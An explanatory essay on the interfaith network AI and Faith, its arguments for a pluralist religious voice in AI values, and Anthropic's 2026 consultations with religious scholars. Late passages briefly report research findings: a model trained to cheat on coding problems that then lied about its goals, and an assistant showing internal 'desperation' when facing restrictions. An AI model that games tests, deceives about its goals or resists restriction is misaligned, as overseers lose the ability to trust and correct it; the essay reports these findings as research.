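# AI and Faith: an interfaith network's case for religious input into AI values

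## What AI and Faith is and what it set out to do

AI and Faith is a Seattle-based nonprofit network of technologists, clergy and scholars from several religions who work on the ethics of artificial intelligence. David Brenner, a retired lawyer, founded it with Thomas Osborn, who develops technology for Christian discipleship. It has used its present name since 2018. Its members argue that religious traditions should have a say in the values of AI systems, and that no one tradition should rule. They call the network pluralist, meaning that it is open to many religious and secular outlooks and gives none authority over the rest.

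The dispute over values comes from the way companies build AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, including its cruelty and errors. Its developers then train it further to favour some answers over others. This work of making an AI system act on intended values is called alignment. It is difficult partly because training may not instil the values the developers wanted. Even if training worked perfectly, somebody would still have to choose those values. If a user asks a chatbot whether to move a frail parent into a care home, the answer relies on some view of duty, and both people and religions differ about duty. "Religious communities see priorities differently," Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

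Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, has published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, and it uses the document in training. Outsiders can read these values and argue with them. Brenner had only just heard of the idea when he gave the 2023 interview in Beatrice Institute's *transcript for episode 84*, and he took the constitution for a layer of programmed rules. That is not quite right, since Claude learns from the document during training and nobody codes its sentences in as commands. His question, "who made the constitution?", applies either way.

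### From Faith Perspectives to AI and Faith

Brenner dates his interest to about 2017. He had advised technology companies on risk as a lawyer but had stopped practising when he found a book in his church's library about machines escaping human control. He thought the idea silly until he saw Bill Gates and Elon Musk quoted on the back. This is the founder's own account, from an interview with Gretchen Huizinga, who sits on AI and Faith's board. Brenner and others tried out programmes on AI and religion at that church and at another beside Amazon's campus. People liked them, and the organisers began to gather professors, pastors and engineers.

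By late 2017 seven organisations in and around Seattle had joined in a consortium. AI and Faith's *Announcing the Formation of "Faith Perspectives on AI"* gives their names:

- the Muslim Association of Puget Sound, in Redmond
- Temple De Hirsch Sinai, a synagogue
- University Presbyterian Church, where Brenner was a leader
- Union Church, the one beside Amazon
- Seattle Pacific University's School of Business and Economics
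- TheoTech, a Christian technology company
- the University of Washington's comparative religion programme

Their complaint concerned the Partnership on AI, a body that Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had set up to study AI's effects on society. The founders thought it a worthwhile venture with a gap in it. Of its twenty partners from outside the five companies, they could find only one with a religious orientation, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution. (AI and Faith has since joined the Partnership itself.)

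The founders were also responding to the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had written in *Homo Deus* that the scriptures have nothing to say about genetic engineering or AI, and that "most priests, rabbis and muftis don't understand the latest breakthroughs" in biology and computing. They replied that hundreds if not thousands of skilled technologists around Seattle are religious, and that their congregations could draw on what they know. This answers a slightly different charge, since Harari was writing about clergy and texts and the reply is mostly about lay members. On the traditions themselves, the founders pointed to thousands of years of thought about the value of human life and to more recent religious work on bioengineering and drugs, though they gave no example of the recent work.

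The model for the consortium came from public health. Brenner had co-chaired a committee of the Washington Global Health Alliance, an association of health organisations that included the Gates Foundation and the University of Washington. World Vision, by Brenner's account the world's largest religious relief agency, had its offices nearby, but the Gates Foundation was not talking to it. The alliance made room for religious groups. Brenner told the Beatrice Institute that he learned there that people of different beliefs get a lot done if a third party supplies the structure and they care about the topic and can discuss it with respect. He expected the same arrangement to work for AI, with the area's big mosque, synagogue and Presbyterian church taking part together, partly because secular experts would listen more readily to several religions than to one.

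The group launched as AI and Faith in 2018. Its launch statement has a passage headed "Three Things We Are Not". First, the group was not theologically ecumenical, meaning that it did not seek a shared doctrine. It presupposed "some basic common values" and thought a common theology unnecessary, so people of several religions could cooperate while keeping their own beliefs, as in ordinary interfaith work. Second, it would not speak with a single voice, since it wanted to be a channel for thoughtful individuals to give their own views. Third, it was not only for believers. Ethicists, scholars of religion and data professionals without a faith could join if they saw the use of having religious people in the discussion.

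AI and Faith declines to speak with one voice. Its articles carry a disclaimer that the views belong to the authors and editors and do not necessarily reflect those of the network or its leadership. It appears even under Brenner's fundraising appeal and the executive director's plans for the coming year. An article on the site is therefore much stronger evidence of what one member thinks than of anything the network has agreed.

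The founders wanted religious people to earn a place in the AI ethics debate through deep technical knowledge and long work on values, "not simply by claiming strong ethical traditions". To do this, they planned to find out who was already in the debate, pair religious scholarship with engineering knowledge, and open a two-way channel with AI companies. They also wanted to diversify quickly, "especially to include eastern traditions".

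*Faith groups reckon with artificial intelligence* (Hellmann, 2019), a Seattle Times report, gives an early outside description of the network. Melissa Hellmann met Brenner in the basement of a Lutheran church, where about thirty people had come to hear a theologian speak about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, perhaps even death. Brenner told her that AI had turned "fundamental life questions" into business ones. Yasmin Ali, a Muslim member whose company trains people for technology jobs, was worried about AI tools that profile minorities, most clearly China's use of facial recognition on Uighur Muslims, and wanted more diversity among AI developers.

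The network reached a national readership in July 2021, when Linda Kinstler wrote about it in the New York Times article *Can Silicon Valley Find God?*, which features more than half a dozen of its experts and partners. In the passages that AI and Faith (2021) reprinted, Kinstler describes a bridge-building organisation that wants to keep technology workers from thinking they must reinvent morality, and to help them resist the pull of unlimited profit. She described the basic goal as bringing some "humility and historicity" to an industry that has often wanted neither. Her sentence also referred to similar groups she had come across in Toronto, San Francisco, London and elsewhere, but AI and Faith replaces them with an ellipsis when it quotes her on its home page. The cut is honest enough, but it makes the network look more alone in the field than Kinstler found it.

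### Members, money and mission

Brenner counted 130 experts in 2023. AI and Faith's *Our Experts*, an undated page, now lists 223. They include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advised Pope Francis on AI; Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI; and a chaplain of the US House of Representatives. The list also includes Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches about science and religion at St. John's University in Minnesota, and Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center. Many of the people listed are advisers with full-time jobs elsewhere. Brenner puts the teams that run the network at several dozen people.

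The network now names five religions: Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. Of the 35 organisations in AI and Faith's *Our Partners*, more than half are Christian, three are Muslim, two are Jewish and none is Hindu or Buddhist. The eastern traditions that the founders wanted to include in 2018 are represented mainly by individuals, such as the Kyoto monk Shoukei Matsumoto and Raja Kanuri, who studies Vedic ethics in Amsterdam. All seven founders are still with the network in some form.

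AI and Faith relied on volunteers for most of its history. Its first executive director, Greg Cootsona, started on October 1, 2025, after a search that drew more than sixty applicants. He is a Presbyterian pastor who lectures in comparative religion at California State University, Chico, and he helped found Science for the Church, a nonprofit that brings science into congregations. In *Looking Forward to 2026*, he rejects the views that AI will save everything or ruin everything, but admits he leans slightly toward the optimists.

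A $360,000 grant from the Murdock Trust, a foundation, helps fund his post in shrinking instalments over three years. AI and Faith's *Getting Up to Speed on AI&F's Strong 2025* (2025) also records a grant of almost $500,000, shared with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, for teaching materials for churches and mosques. That money comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). In AI and Faith's *Will You Help Us Move Strong into 2026 with our Vital Mission?* (2025), Brenner put the year's budget for all other expenses at $130,000, of which individual donors had so far covered $92,000. Cootsona also mentions a collaboration on a grant that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, awarded to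 a regional body of the Presbyterian Church (USA).

In 2025, AI and Faith's 18 research fellows, under research director Mark Graves, met monthly to present their work and drafted grant proposals on subjects such as compassionate AI. The editors published more than three dozen original articles in the monthly newsletter, and the podcast team released 25 episodes. The network also held 24 internal discussions.

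AI and Faith's current mission, according to its *About Us*, is to help religious communities, technologists and civil society grow in wisdom, serve human dignity and take a responsible part in how technology develops. The mission has five "strategic pillars": wisdom and human formation, education and public understanding, interfaith dialogue and community, research and thought leadership, and responsible innovation. Only the last is directly about how AI is built. Cootsona's five directions for 2026 have a similar emphasis. He wants a curriculum for religious communities, a wider reach for the publications and podcasts, an affinity group for each of the five religions, projects specific to one religion, and perhaps a conference. These would add to the existing projects, not replace them, but none involves approaching an AI company. A two-way channel with the industry was one of the three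 goals in the 2018 launch statement.

### Employee groups and the certification plan

One long-running project aims to influence the industry from the inside. Many large American companies let staff form employee resource groups around a shared background, and some of these groups are now religious. Since May 2021 AI and Faith has worked with them to help technology workers develop a personal ethics of AI. At the groups' annual conference in Washington, AI and Faith's members run panels and workshops on how to get from a belief to a position on one's own work. Brenner's examples of such work are a surveillance tool, facial recognition software and an algorithm for personnel decisions. Employees are supposed to decide whether it is all right to build the product, and if so why, and then compare their answer with the company's own justification. They are also supposed to support the company's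 ethics officers, whom Brenner sees as caught between principle and profit. The project makes sensible use of people who already work at these companies, but Brenner's review of 2025 gives no example of it changing a product.

The other large project concerns apps that religious organisations themselves use. It began in October 2023 and was to run through 2026. AI and Faith set out to write ethical standards for such apps, with an audit and a certificate, and to hand the scheme to an independent nonprofit. The scheme is modelled on the Evangelical Council for Financial Accountability, which vouches for the financial conduct of Christian organisations. *Governing AI in God's house* (2026), an article by AI and Faith's experts republished by Evangelical Focus, explains the need for it. Churches increasingly use management software that analyses members' data, often without meaningful consent.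 A system might read a prayer request as a sign of mental illness. The experts propose combining a biblical framework named TRUST with existing technical standards from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and adding independent assessment and continued monitoring. The scheme covers only Christian apps, though AI and Faith hopes it can serve as a model for other faiths.

In October 2025 twelve people from ministries, seminaries and technology firms met for two days at Dallas Theological Seminary to design a certificate. They named it Parapet, after the command in Deuteronomy to build a wall around a flat roof so that nobody falls off. Their main worry was that large ministries wanted a certificate they could trust and would not commit to an unproven one, but it could not be proved without such commitments. So they settled on four levels, beginning with a free self-assessment that any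 developer could take, and decided to recruit ten well-known founding partners. In *Building a Parapet*, which credits its first draft to "Digital Claude", AI and Faith promised the free tool within three to six months and all four levels within eighteen.

The tool should therefore have appeared by about April 2026, but AI and Faith does not seem to have announced it or certified any app. In AI and Faith's *2026 Missional AI Summit Features Strong Focus on Responsibility* (2026), a report on a conference for makers of Christian apps, Brenner still calls Parapet a project and mentions it only because a speaker had pointed to its framework. The eighteen months end in about April 2027, some months after the whole project was due to finish.

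## The argument for giving religious traditions a voice but not control

AI and Faith declines to take a single position, so its argument is best read in the words of individual members. Brenner gives the fullest version in a 2023 interview published by Beatrice Institute. Noreen Herzfeld, Brian Patrick Green and Gretchen Huizinga each add to it, though they do not always agree with him or with each other.

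### Brenner's case

When Brenner began reading about AI, he decided that its big questions were the same as those of faith: who we are compared with the things we make, whether we have free will, what life and work are for, and where our standards of truth and justice come from. Religious people have argued about these questions for up to four thousand years and have kept applying their answers to new circumstances. That is a good reason to read what they wrote, but a weaker reason to trust any particular conclusion, since the traditions reached different ones.

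Brenner also denies that anyone in the debate is neutral. He argues that everyone who works on AI ethics brings a story about what human beings are, and values that follow from it. In the Christian story, God made the world, people fell into sin, Christ redeems them, and God will restore what they broke. Secular ethicists, he says, usually bring a humanism inherited from the Enlightenment, in which people deserve fairness and respect for reasons that nobody explains. That criticism may be fair to the average corporate list of AI principles, but it is unfair to Kant and Mill, who explained their reasons at length. Brenner wants both sides to state their values, explain where they come from, and then ask what difference they make to a product. For example, he says that Jews and Christians who believe in the Fall expect people to misuse any tool that allows misuse, however good the tool is.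 A security engineer would expect the same without believing in the Fall, so the two sides may agree more about practice than about reasons.

Brenner also appeals to the number of believers, estimating that three quarters of the world's people follow one of the network's five religions. He calls the customers and voters among them a large lever. Those who work inside technology companies are a smaller lever, but much closer to the development of the technology. This argument is about representation, while the appeal to four thousand years of thought is about wisdom. Brenner relies on both without ranking them, but they can require companies to consult different people. Companies that want wisdom should talk to scholars, including those from tiny traditions, which may have as much to offer as huge ones. Representing the public would instead mean asking ordinary believers, which will give Christians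 and Muslims most of the say.

He ends his argument by asking who made the constitution. He accepts that chatbots need a moral framework, but thinks it "shouldn't just be what bubbles up from big tech". Herzfeld supports this view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Social Justice Webinar*, where she argues that if everyone leaves the matter to the companies, they will end up deciding according to profit. Josh Franklin, a rabbi on the same panel, wanted religious leaders to sit on AI ethics committees with philosophers and ethicists. He knew of no such committee, and pointed out that clergy can join one only if someone invites them.

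Brenner then limits his claim, saying that religious institutions are just as corrupt as the rest of the world, so believers should join the debate from "a position of equal corruption". They can offer some wisdom, but no record of better behaviour. He hopes that speaking jointly will win over secular experts, but it restricts members to what their religions share. Among themselves, they can say what they actually believe, which Brenner enjoys. He has been amazed at how far the network's Jewish and Muslim research fellows agree that ethics should rest on law, while his own account of Christianity puts grace and a change of heart first.

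Huizinga, Brenner's interviewer, asked whether this meant building one chatbot for Catholics, another for Sunni Muslims and so on. Brenner thought that was the best outcome, and he did not want a chatbot that "just makes up a new religion" out of pieces of the old ones. He did not particularly advocate religious variety for its own sake, and mentioned that Jesus made exclusive claims, but he accepted that variety exists. His answer works well for a chatbot that a mosque or a diocese runs for its own members. It is much less useful for Claude or ChatGPT, because people of every religion and none use them, and they need some default way of answering a stranger's moral question.

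### What Herzfeld, Green and Huizinga add

Herzfeld taught computer science before she took a doctorate in theology. In the 1980s, it bothered her that researchers kept trying to make computers like people, when computers are most useful for things people do badly. Her book *In Our Image* (2002) approaches this through the statement in Genesis that God made humans in his image. Theologians have read it in three main ways. On the substantive reading, the image is something people possess, usually reason. On the functional reading, it is the job of governing the earth on God's behalf. On the relational reading, which Herzfeld takes from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, it lies in people's relationships with God and with each other.

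She first understood the image of God as reason, and later as relationship. In The UpWords Podcast's *What Does It Mean to Be Human in the Age of AI?* she explains that if the image were intellect, people would have it to different degrees, and someone in a coma would have very little. The relational reading avoids this problem. It also means that human worth does not decrease when a machine is more intelligent than we are.

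In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), Herzfeld asks whether a person can have an authentic relationship with an AI. She again uses Barth, who set four conditions: look the other in the eye, speak to and hear the other, help the other, and do it gladly. In the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, she grants that AI is pretty good at conversation and that computers help us all the time. But she says AI fails the last condition, because acting gladly takes consciousness, free will and emotion. In Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 67*, she describes emotion as starting in the body. A hiker hears rustling where there are bears, her heart races, and her brain then interprets the noise and the racing heart as fear. A computer can detect the noise and work out a response, but it lacks the bodily reaction.

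Anyone who thinks that emotion depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, will reject this argument. But her practical worry applies whether or not robots can feel. She retells a story from the sociologist Sherry Turkle about a woman in a nursing home who became so attached to a robotic baby that she ignored her own grandchild, who had come to visit.

Herzfeld advises people who are thinking of trying AI not to use it at all, mainly for ecological reasons. She says that AI is on a collision course with the climate and that an AI answer takes ten times the energy of an ordinary web search, though she gives no source for that figure. She makes an exception for narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. Brenner, by contrast, compares AI to the money in Jesus's parable of the talents, where the master punishes the servant who buries his share instead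 of putting it to use. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Transhuman, the Posthuman, & the Truly Human*, Green says Christians should be "techno-progressive" of a particular kind, using technology for human development.

Green is also the most practical of the four. He teaches AI ethics to engineers and, according to AI and Faith, co-wrote the Ethics in Technology Practice materials for companies. His main theme is moral formation, which means shaping good character through teaching, example and practice rather than obedience to a list of rules. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Pope is Warning About AI*, he says religions have discussed this for thousands of years and asks what they could teach developers who want a model to be good. An engineer who doesn't accept monks' theology could still learn from how they train novices. This is probably the easiest version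 of the case for people outside the religions to accept.

But Green also writes, in *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future with Divine, Human, and Artificial Intelligence*, that AI should respect freedom of speech and religion "with the constant awareness that objective moral truths do exist". *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, an Associated Press report (Fauria, 2026), quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view. If there are objective moral truths, that average could be wrong. But somebody would still have to say what those truths are, and believers and non-believers still disagree about that.

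Huizinga makes the strongest claim. In her dissertation, *Righteous AI* (2022), she argues that humanist ethical principles are necessary but insufficient for good AI, even when governments turn them into law. Ethics requires people to be good, she argues, but gives them neither a convincing reason nor the power to do it, so it loses out to money and ambition. She says Christianity supplies both through God's grace. She interviewed Christians who work on AI or its ethics, 21 of them according to AI and Faith's *Congrats to AI&F Research Fellow Dr. Gretchen Huizinga on "Righteous AI"*, and reports that they confirmed her thesis. The interviews could hardly have tested it, because everyone in the sample was Christian and the study did not compare how Christian and secular developers behave.

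Even if Huizinga is right, her claim concerns the people who build AI much more than the AI itself. One of her interviewees said he "wouldn't know how to optimize for mercy". She opposes work on machine ethics because she believes God gave moral responsibility to humans and they cannot delegate it. Herzfeld argued in the Beatrice Institute interview that if some set of rules could make human society ethical, we would have found it by now, so she does not expect one to work for computers. Brenner wants religious people to help write the moral framework, but two of his closest allies have doubted that a machine can do much with one.

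### A rule that two religions share

Herzfeld's work on autonomous weapons is the best example of what religious input might look like. These weapons select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. She explains that the American military distinguishes between a human in the loop, who shares decisions with the weapon, a human on the loop, who can only override it, and a human off the loop, who can do neither.

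In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, she compares two traditions. Christian just war theory permits a war only as a last resort, and only if it has a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention and a reasonable chance of success. The fighting must be proportional, which roughly means that the harm must not be excessive for what it achieves, and civilians must not be the main targets. Islam calls warfare the lesser jihad and the struggle against one's own sins the greater. It also requires proportionality and protects non-combatants.

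A Christian and a Muslim who disagree about who Jesus was can still both judge a weapon by the same test of whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians and identify when an attack would do too much harm. If it can't, both have grounds to oppose letting it fire on its own.

The shared test does not settle whether to build such weapons. Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks they would fight more justly than soldiers because they would not kill out of anger or revenge. Herzfeld suspects that the only ethic an army will build into a weapon is to win. She also fears that leaders will go to war more readily when they have no dead soldiers to explain to the public, that the fighting will become too fast for human decisions, and that nobody will be accountable for war crimes. These are mostly predictions about armies and machines, and theologians have no special knowledge of either.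 They can supply the standard, but judging whether a given weapon meets it requires other evidence.

Christians also disagree among themselves. Huizinga writes that the Vatican has consistently pressed for a total ban on autonomous weapons, while other Christians defend them because hostile powers are building them anyway. The international law of war already requires proportionality and the protection of civilians, so the two theologies add nothing new to these rules. They do give believers their own reasons to support the rules, which is useful because people defend a rule harder when they hold it for their own reasons.

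### A question on which they conflict

Abortion is a much harder test. Suppose a pregnant woman tells a chatbot that her doctors think the pregnancy may kill her, and asks whether it would be wrong to end it. Jewish law does not treat the foetus as a full person, and it requires an abortion if that is the only way to save her. Muslim jurists disagree about which reasons justify an abortion and how late it can be done, but they generally permit one to save the mother's life. The Catholic Church forbids direct abortion even then, although it allows some treatments that cause the death of the foetus as a side effect. A blended answer could not be faithful to both Jewish law and Catholic teaching.

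Brenner's method of laying the views side by side still helps somewhat here. The chatbot could describe each position accurately, ask whether the woman belongs to a tradition, and suggest someone in it she could talk to. That would be better than presenting one view as the view of religion in general. But if she has no religion, or asks the chatbot what it thinks, it might reply that the decision is hers. Many people would consider that the decent answer, but it is also a moral position, and a Catholic who believes abortion kills a child has reason to reject it.

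Somebody at the company has to choose what the chatbot does in such a case. This makes it awkward for religions to ask for a voice but decline control, because control then stays with the company, and Brenner did not want the company to hold it alone. He could reply that a company that has heard the arguments will choose better than one that has not. That is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than his question about the constitution might suggest.

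It is also unclear how often such conflicts will come up. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025), a law article, cites the Jewish scholar David Zvi Kalman, who asked in 2024 whether Muslim, Catholic and Jewish approaches to AI differ or are essentially identical. Kalman thought it was too early to say. If they are nearly identical, a joint religious voice will be easy to organise, but there will be less reason to consult each tradition separately.

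### How much influence the members want

Statements by Brenner and Huizinga support giving religious traditions a voice but not control. Huizinga writes that she has no wish to silence other voices or set up a "techno-theocracy", and that Christianity seeks to become policy only in the hearts of believers. Green's defence of religious freedom also supports this position, though he insists on objective moral truths and leaves open how much weight they should carry against what users want.

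Herzfeld goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations webinar on foreign policy. After asking "alignment with whose values?", she contrasts a Vatican statement about inequality with remarks by Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. She urges religious leaders to speak out often and loudly so that AI is aligned more with "our values" than with those of the people building the machines. She does not say how far this shift in influence should go. The other speaker, Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology at Villanova University, said that religion "can't dictate how we form" and should serve as a guide.

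### Objections

Brenner himself raises the obvious objection, which is religion's own record. He says plenty of people think sectarian religion is the last thing anyone needs at the table. At the same webinar, Gabriel Salguero, president of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, asked what to do about bad actors and bad theology. Delio proposed asking whether a religion creates unity and promotes love, which is a reasonable test, but every sect believes it passes. Another participant, Azza Karam, argued more sharply that religions are backing political regimes already at war with each other, so it is idealistic to assume their leaders will help. Karam also asked how to educate religious leaders about AI. Herzfeld answered that part by describing a programme that teaches science in seminaries, but better-informed clergy may still back their own side in a war.

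The best defence against bad religion is the limit Brenner sets, that no tradition rules. People from other traditions, or from none, can then contradict a cruel or foolish theology. This only works if the group is mixed, so the choice of whom to invite is very important.

Non-believers also have a complaint. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology whom Huizinga quotes, argues that religious systems "speak only to their believers" and so make poor candidates for a global ethics of technology. Huizinga replies that no ethics will be a good candidate unless it agrees with the reality of a good and loving God. Only a believer could accept that reply, so it tends to support Vallor's point. Huizinga also argues that a secular framework is itself religious, since it embraces atheism. But a framework can leave God out without denying that God exists. A Muslim nurse and an atheist nurse can follow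 the same rule about keeping patients' secrets without giving anything up. The weapons example suggests a better answer to Vallor, which is that believers can bring religious reasons as long as they propose rules that other people can accept for reasons of their own.

The most searching criticism comes from people who study religion. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told Fauria that companies may be treating religion as a rule book from which to extract moral principles. That view fits religions built around scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Using it to train AI could favour those traditions and distort others whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, adds that Buddhists and Hindus did not think of their traditions as clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived. Paolo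 Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI "just throws it all together" and makes sense of none of it. His concern is close to Brenner's fear of an invented religion.

Keane's warning was about AI companies, but it applies to AI and Faith too. Brenner's plan to list and compare everyone's values assumes that each religion can be summed up as a set of values. He sums up Christianity in a couple of sentences by quoting the commandments to love God and one's neighbour. A Hindu whose religion consists largely of household ritual and family duty might have trouble doing the same. The network also has no Hindu or Buddhist partner organisations, so it is short of people who could correct this assumption.

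This criticism applies less to Green and Herzfeld, because both care more about how people become good than about lists of principles. Anthropic takes a similar position in a blog post that Fauria quotes, saying it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and is looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". Yet Herzfeld told The UpWords Podcast that people pick up the wisdom of how to live a Christian life by watching other Christians, and that it is "not just a bunch of precepts or commandments". If so, much of what the companies hope to learn from religion may never have been written down, whereas language models learn mainly from writing.

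## What happened when the network approached AI companies and congregations

AI and Faith eventually joined the Partnership on AI, the industry-backed body whose shortage of religious partners had bothered the founders in 2017. The Associated Press, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and three other nonprofits joined at the same time. The Partnership's announcement is undated, but it quotes Rebecca Finlay as chief executive, and she took up that post in late 2021, so the network joined then or later. Brenner said he was thrilled and eager to work with the other partners, who numbered more than a hundred. There seems to be no public record of any guideline or product that changed because AI and Faith was a member.

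The network's contact with Anthropic is much better documented. It was Anthropic that approached members of AI and Faith, though, and it seems to have invited them as individuals.

### Green's review and the court brief

Green reviewed Claude's constitution, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I*. The acknowledgements in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thank unnamed "external reviewers", and he is presumably one of them. His comments do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any sentence in the constitution is there because of him.

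His other intervention was public. Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the government responded by blocking its departments and contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued, and Green and other Catholic scholars then filed a friend-of-the-court brief, a submission from people outside the case. They described the company's limits as "minimal standards of ethical conduct for technical progress". The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown* gives the main argument that lethal autonomous weapons obscure human agency and shift responsibility from people to machines.

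By mid-April 2026 a judge had ruled that the government's block could stay in place while the case continued, according to a Washington Post report that Beliefnet (2026) republished.

The brief is a good example of religious scholars taking a definite position on how a company's product may be used. Green isn't a disinterested witness, since he advised Anthropic on its constitution and took its side in court. He is unlikely to oppose autonomous weapons just to help the company, because the Vatican opposed such weapons long before this dispute. But his ties to Anthropic are relevant when he vouches for its motives.

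### Two days in San Francisco

In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian thinkers to its headquarters. According to *Scientific American*, Cootsona's invitation came by email and Green's through a friend of a friend, after the company had asked around for names.

Cootsona wrote his own account, *Near the Room Where it Happens*, for AI and Faith. On the afternoon of March 30 and all of March 31, he sat in a boardroom with fourteen other Christian scholars, several of them from AI and Faith, and at least four Anthropic staff. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. The Washington Post report on Beliefnet also mentions a private dinner with senior researchers.

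Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who took part, told Fauria that the staff first explained their models in plain terms and the guests then responded. The discussion ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot for literacy lessons. Other participants recalled discussing how Claude should answer people who are grieving, how it should regard being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God".

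Cootsona reports an exchange that shows how religious traditions can conflict. The group was discussing users who despair and may harm themselves, and heard about two answers from an earlier conversation elsewhere. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind such a person that they are a child of God, made in his image, and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had said that the trouble is attachment, and that we have to remember we have no soul. Somebody proposed training Claude to integrate both perspectives. Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that, and he was right to, because the two answers rest on incompatible claims about what a person is. Claude could offer the first to a Catholic and the second to a Buddhist, but a stranger in a crisis may not want either.

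The guests spent the most time with the interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the models. The team published a paper in April reporting that models of this kind seem to have "functional emotions". In one of the experiments, an AI assistant that faced possible restrictions showed internal signs of "desperation". Cootsona's notes include despondent messages Claude had written during failed tasks, such as "I am broken. I cannot fix this." He heard that abuse from users could lead to such responses, and he saw that this pained the staff. An anonymous participant told the Post that some employees did not want to rule out that they were creating something to which they owed a moral duty, while others found the idea unhelpful.

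Green said that AI sentience was not a core topic, but part of the meeting was about what people might owe Claude. AI and Faith usually focuses instead on the values Claude applies to people.

Toward the end, according to Cootsona, someone at Anthropic said, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." He thought this expressed a feeling that a wholly secular framework becomes insufficient at some point, and the Post's anonymous source had the same impression. He did not take it as a request for theologians to guide the training. A company can also find a question too big for its own staff without believing that religion has the answer. It might equally need more philosophers, psychologists and nurses, and Anthropic has since said it plans to consult psychologists and legal scholars too.

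Cootsona was impressed by the company but doubted how much influence the guests had. He concluded that there is no single room where people make the decisions about AI. He wrote that even if Anthropic listened to everything AI and Faith told it, it is not certain what that would mean, and he asked whether the network's experts have enough ethical and technical skill to decide well. Executive directors don't usually express such doubts about an opportunity like this for their own organisation, and his doing so makes the rest of his account easier to trust.

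### The multi-faith meeting and what Anthropic did next

In April Anthropic held another two-day meeting, this time for many religions. According to Quartz, the guests included Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Confucians, Taoists, Mormons, Unitarians and leaders from indigenous African traditions. Scientific American instead describes a late April meeting that included Jews, Hindus, Mormons, Sikhs and members of the Greek Orthodox Church. All of those groups attended a separate roundtable in New York on April 30, so the magazine may have confused the two events.

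On April 23, after the San Francisco meeting, a Muslim participant published his reflections in *The Coming Flood* (Kadous, 2026). His criticism is the most specific that any guest has reported. He found the constitution very Western and focused on the individual. He wrote that it did not discuss faith or community, including the African idea of Ubuntu, that people are who they are through other people, and the ummah, the worldwide community of Muslims. These omissions matter because, in training, Anthropic puts Claude in hypothetical situations and has another AI system, usually an older Claude, score its responses against the constitution. If the constitution does not discuss obligations to a family or a congregation, the scoring does little to train Claude to take them seriously.

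Kadous also thought Anthropic was missing religious knowledge about building character. He compared a saying of the Prophet Muhammad with the company's finding that a model trained to cheat on coding problems went on to lie about its goals and reason about malicious ones in other settings. In the saying, each sin leaves a black dot on the heart. Repentance polishes the heart clean, but if the person keeps sinning, the dots spread until they cover it. The parallel is striking, but Kadous does not explain what the polishing would be for a language model, and an engineer would need to know that before trying it.

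Anthropic reported in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published on May 19, 2026, that it had talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it calls wisdom traditions. It declined to align Claude with any one of them and wanted the model to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth. It hoped the conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution, the values it trains into the model and the behaviours it tests for.

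Anthropic described one experiment that came out of these conversations. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. The company's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision loop, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests.

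The result is promising, but Anthropic gave no figures and did not yet know whether the reminder or the pause was responsible. The researchers could find out by comparing the tool with one that makes Claude pause but returns nothing about ethics. If both worked equally well, neither the reminder's content nor the tradition it came from would matter much. Anthropic promised more results soon but does not seem to have published any. It also did not describe the scholars in that session as religious, so the experiment is weak evidence for the value of religious advice in particular.

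Nobody has publicly traced any change in the constitution or Claude's training to the March or April meetings. The constitution came out in January, before either meeting, so religious advice could have shaped it only through earlier reviewers such as Green. The meetings may still have influenced people at Anthropic in undocumented ways. Green told Scientific American that the company is "looking for what works" and may try religiously informed techniques. He also said that participants were left asking what to do with the information they now had. The consultations continued, and Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*, reported on another in October.

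### Does it matter whether Anthropic is sincere?

Some of the Christian guests at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies during its fight with the government. All four participants who spoke to the Post left believing that the company wanted help. Green told Scientific American that the consultation is "not ethics washing", meaning that the company isn't using religion's moral seriousness to improve its image. He argued that religious thinkers would quickly recognize an insincere effort and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash.

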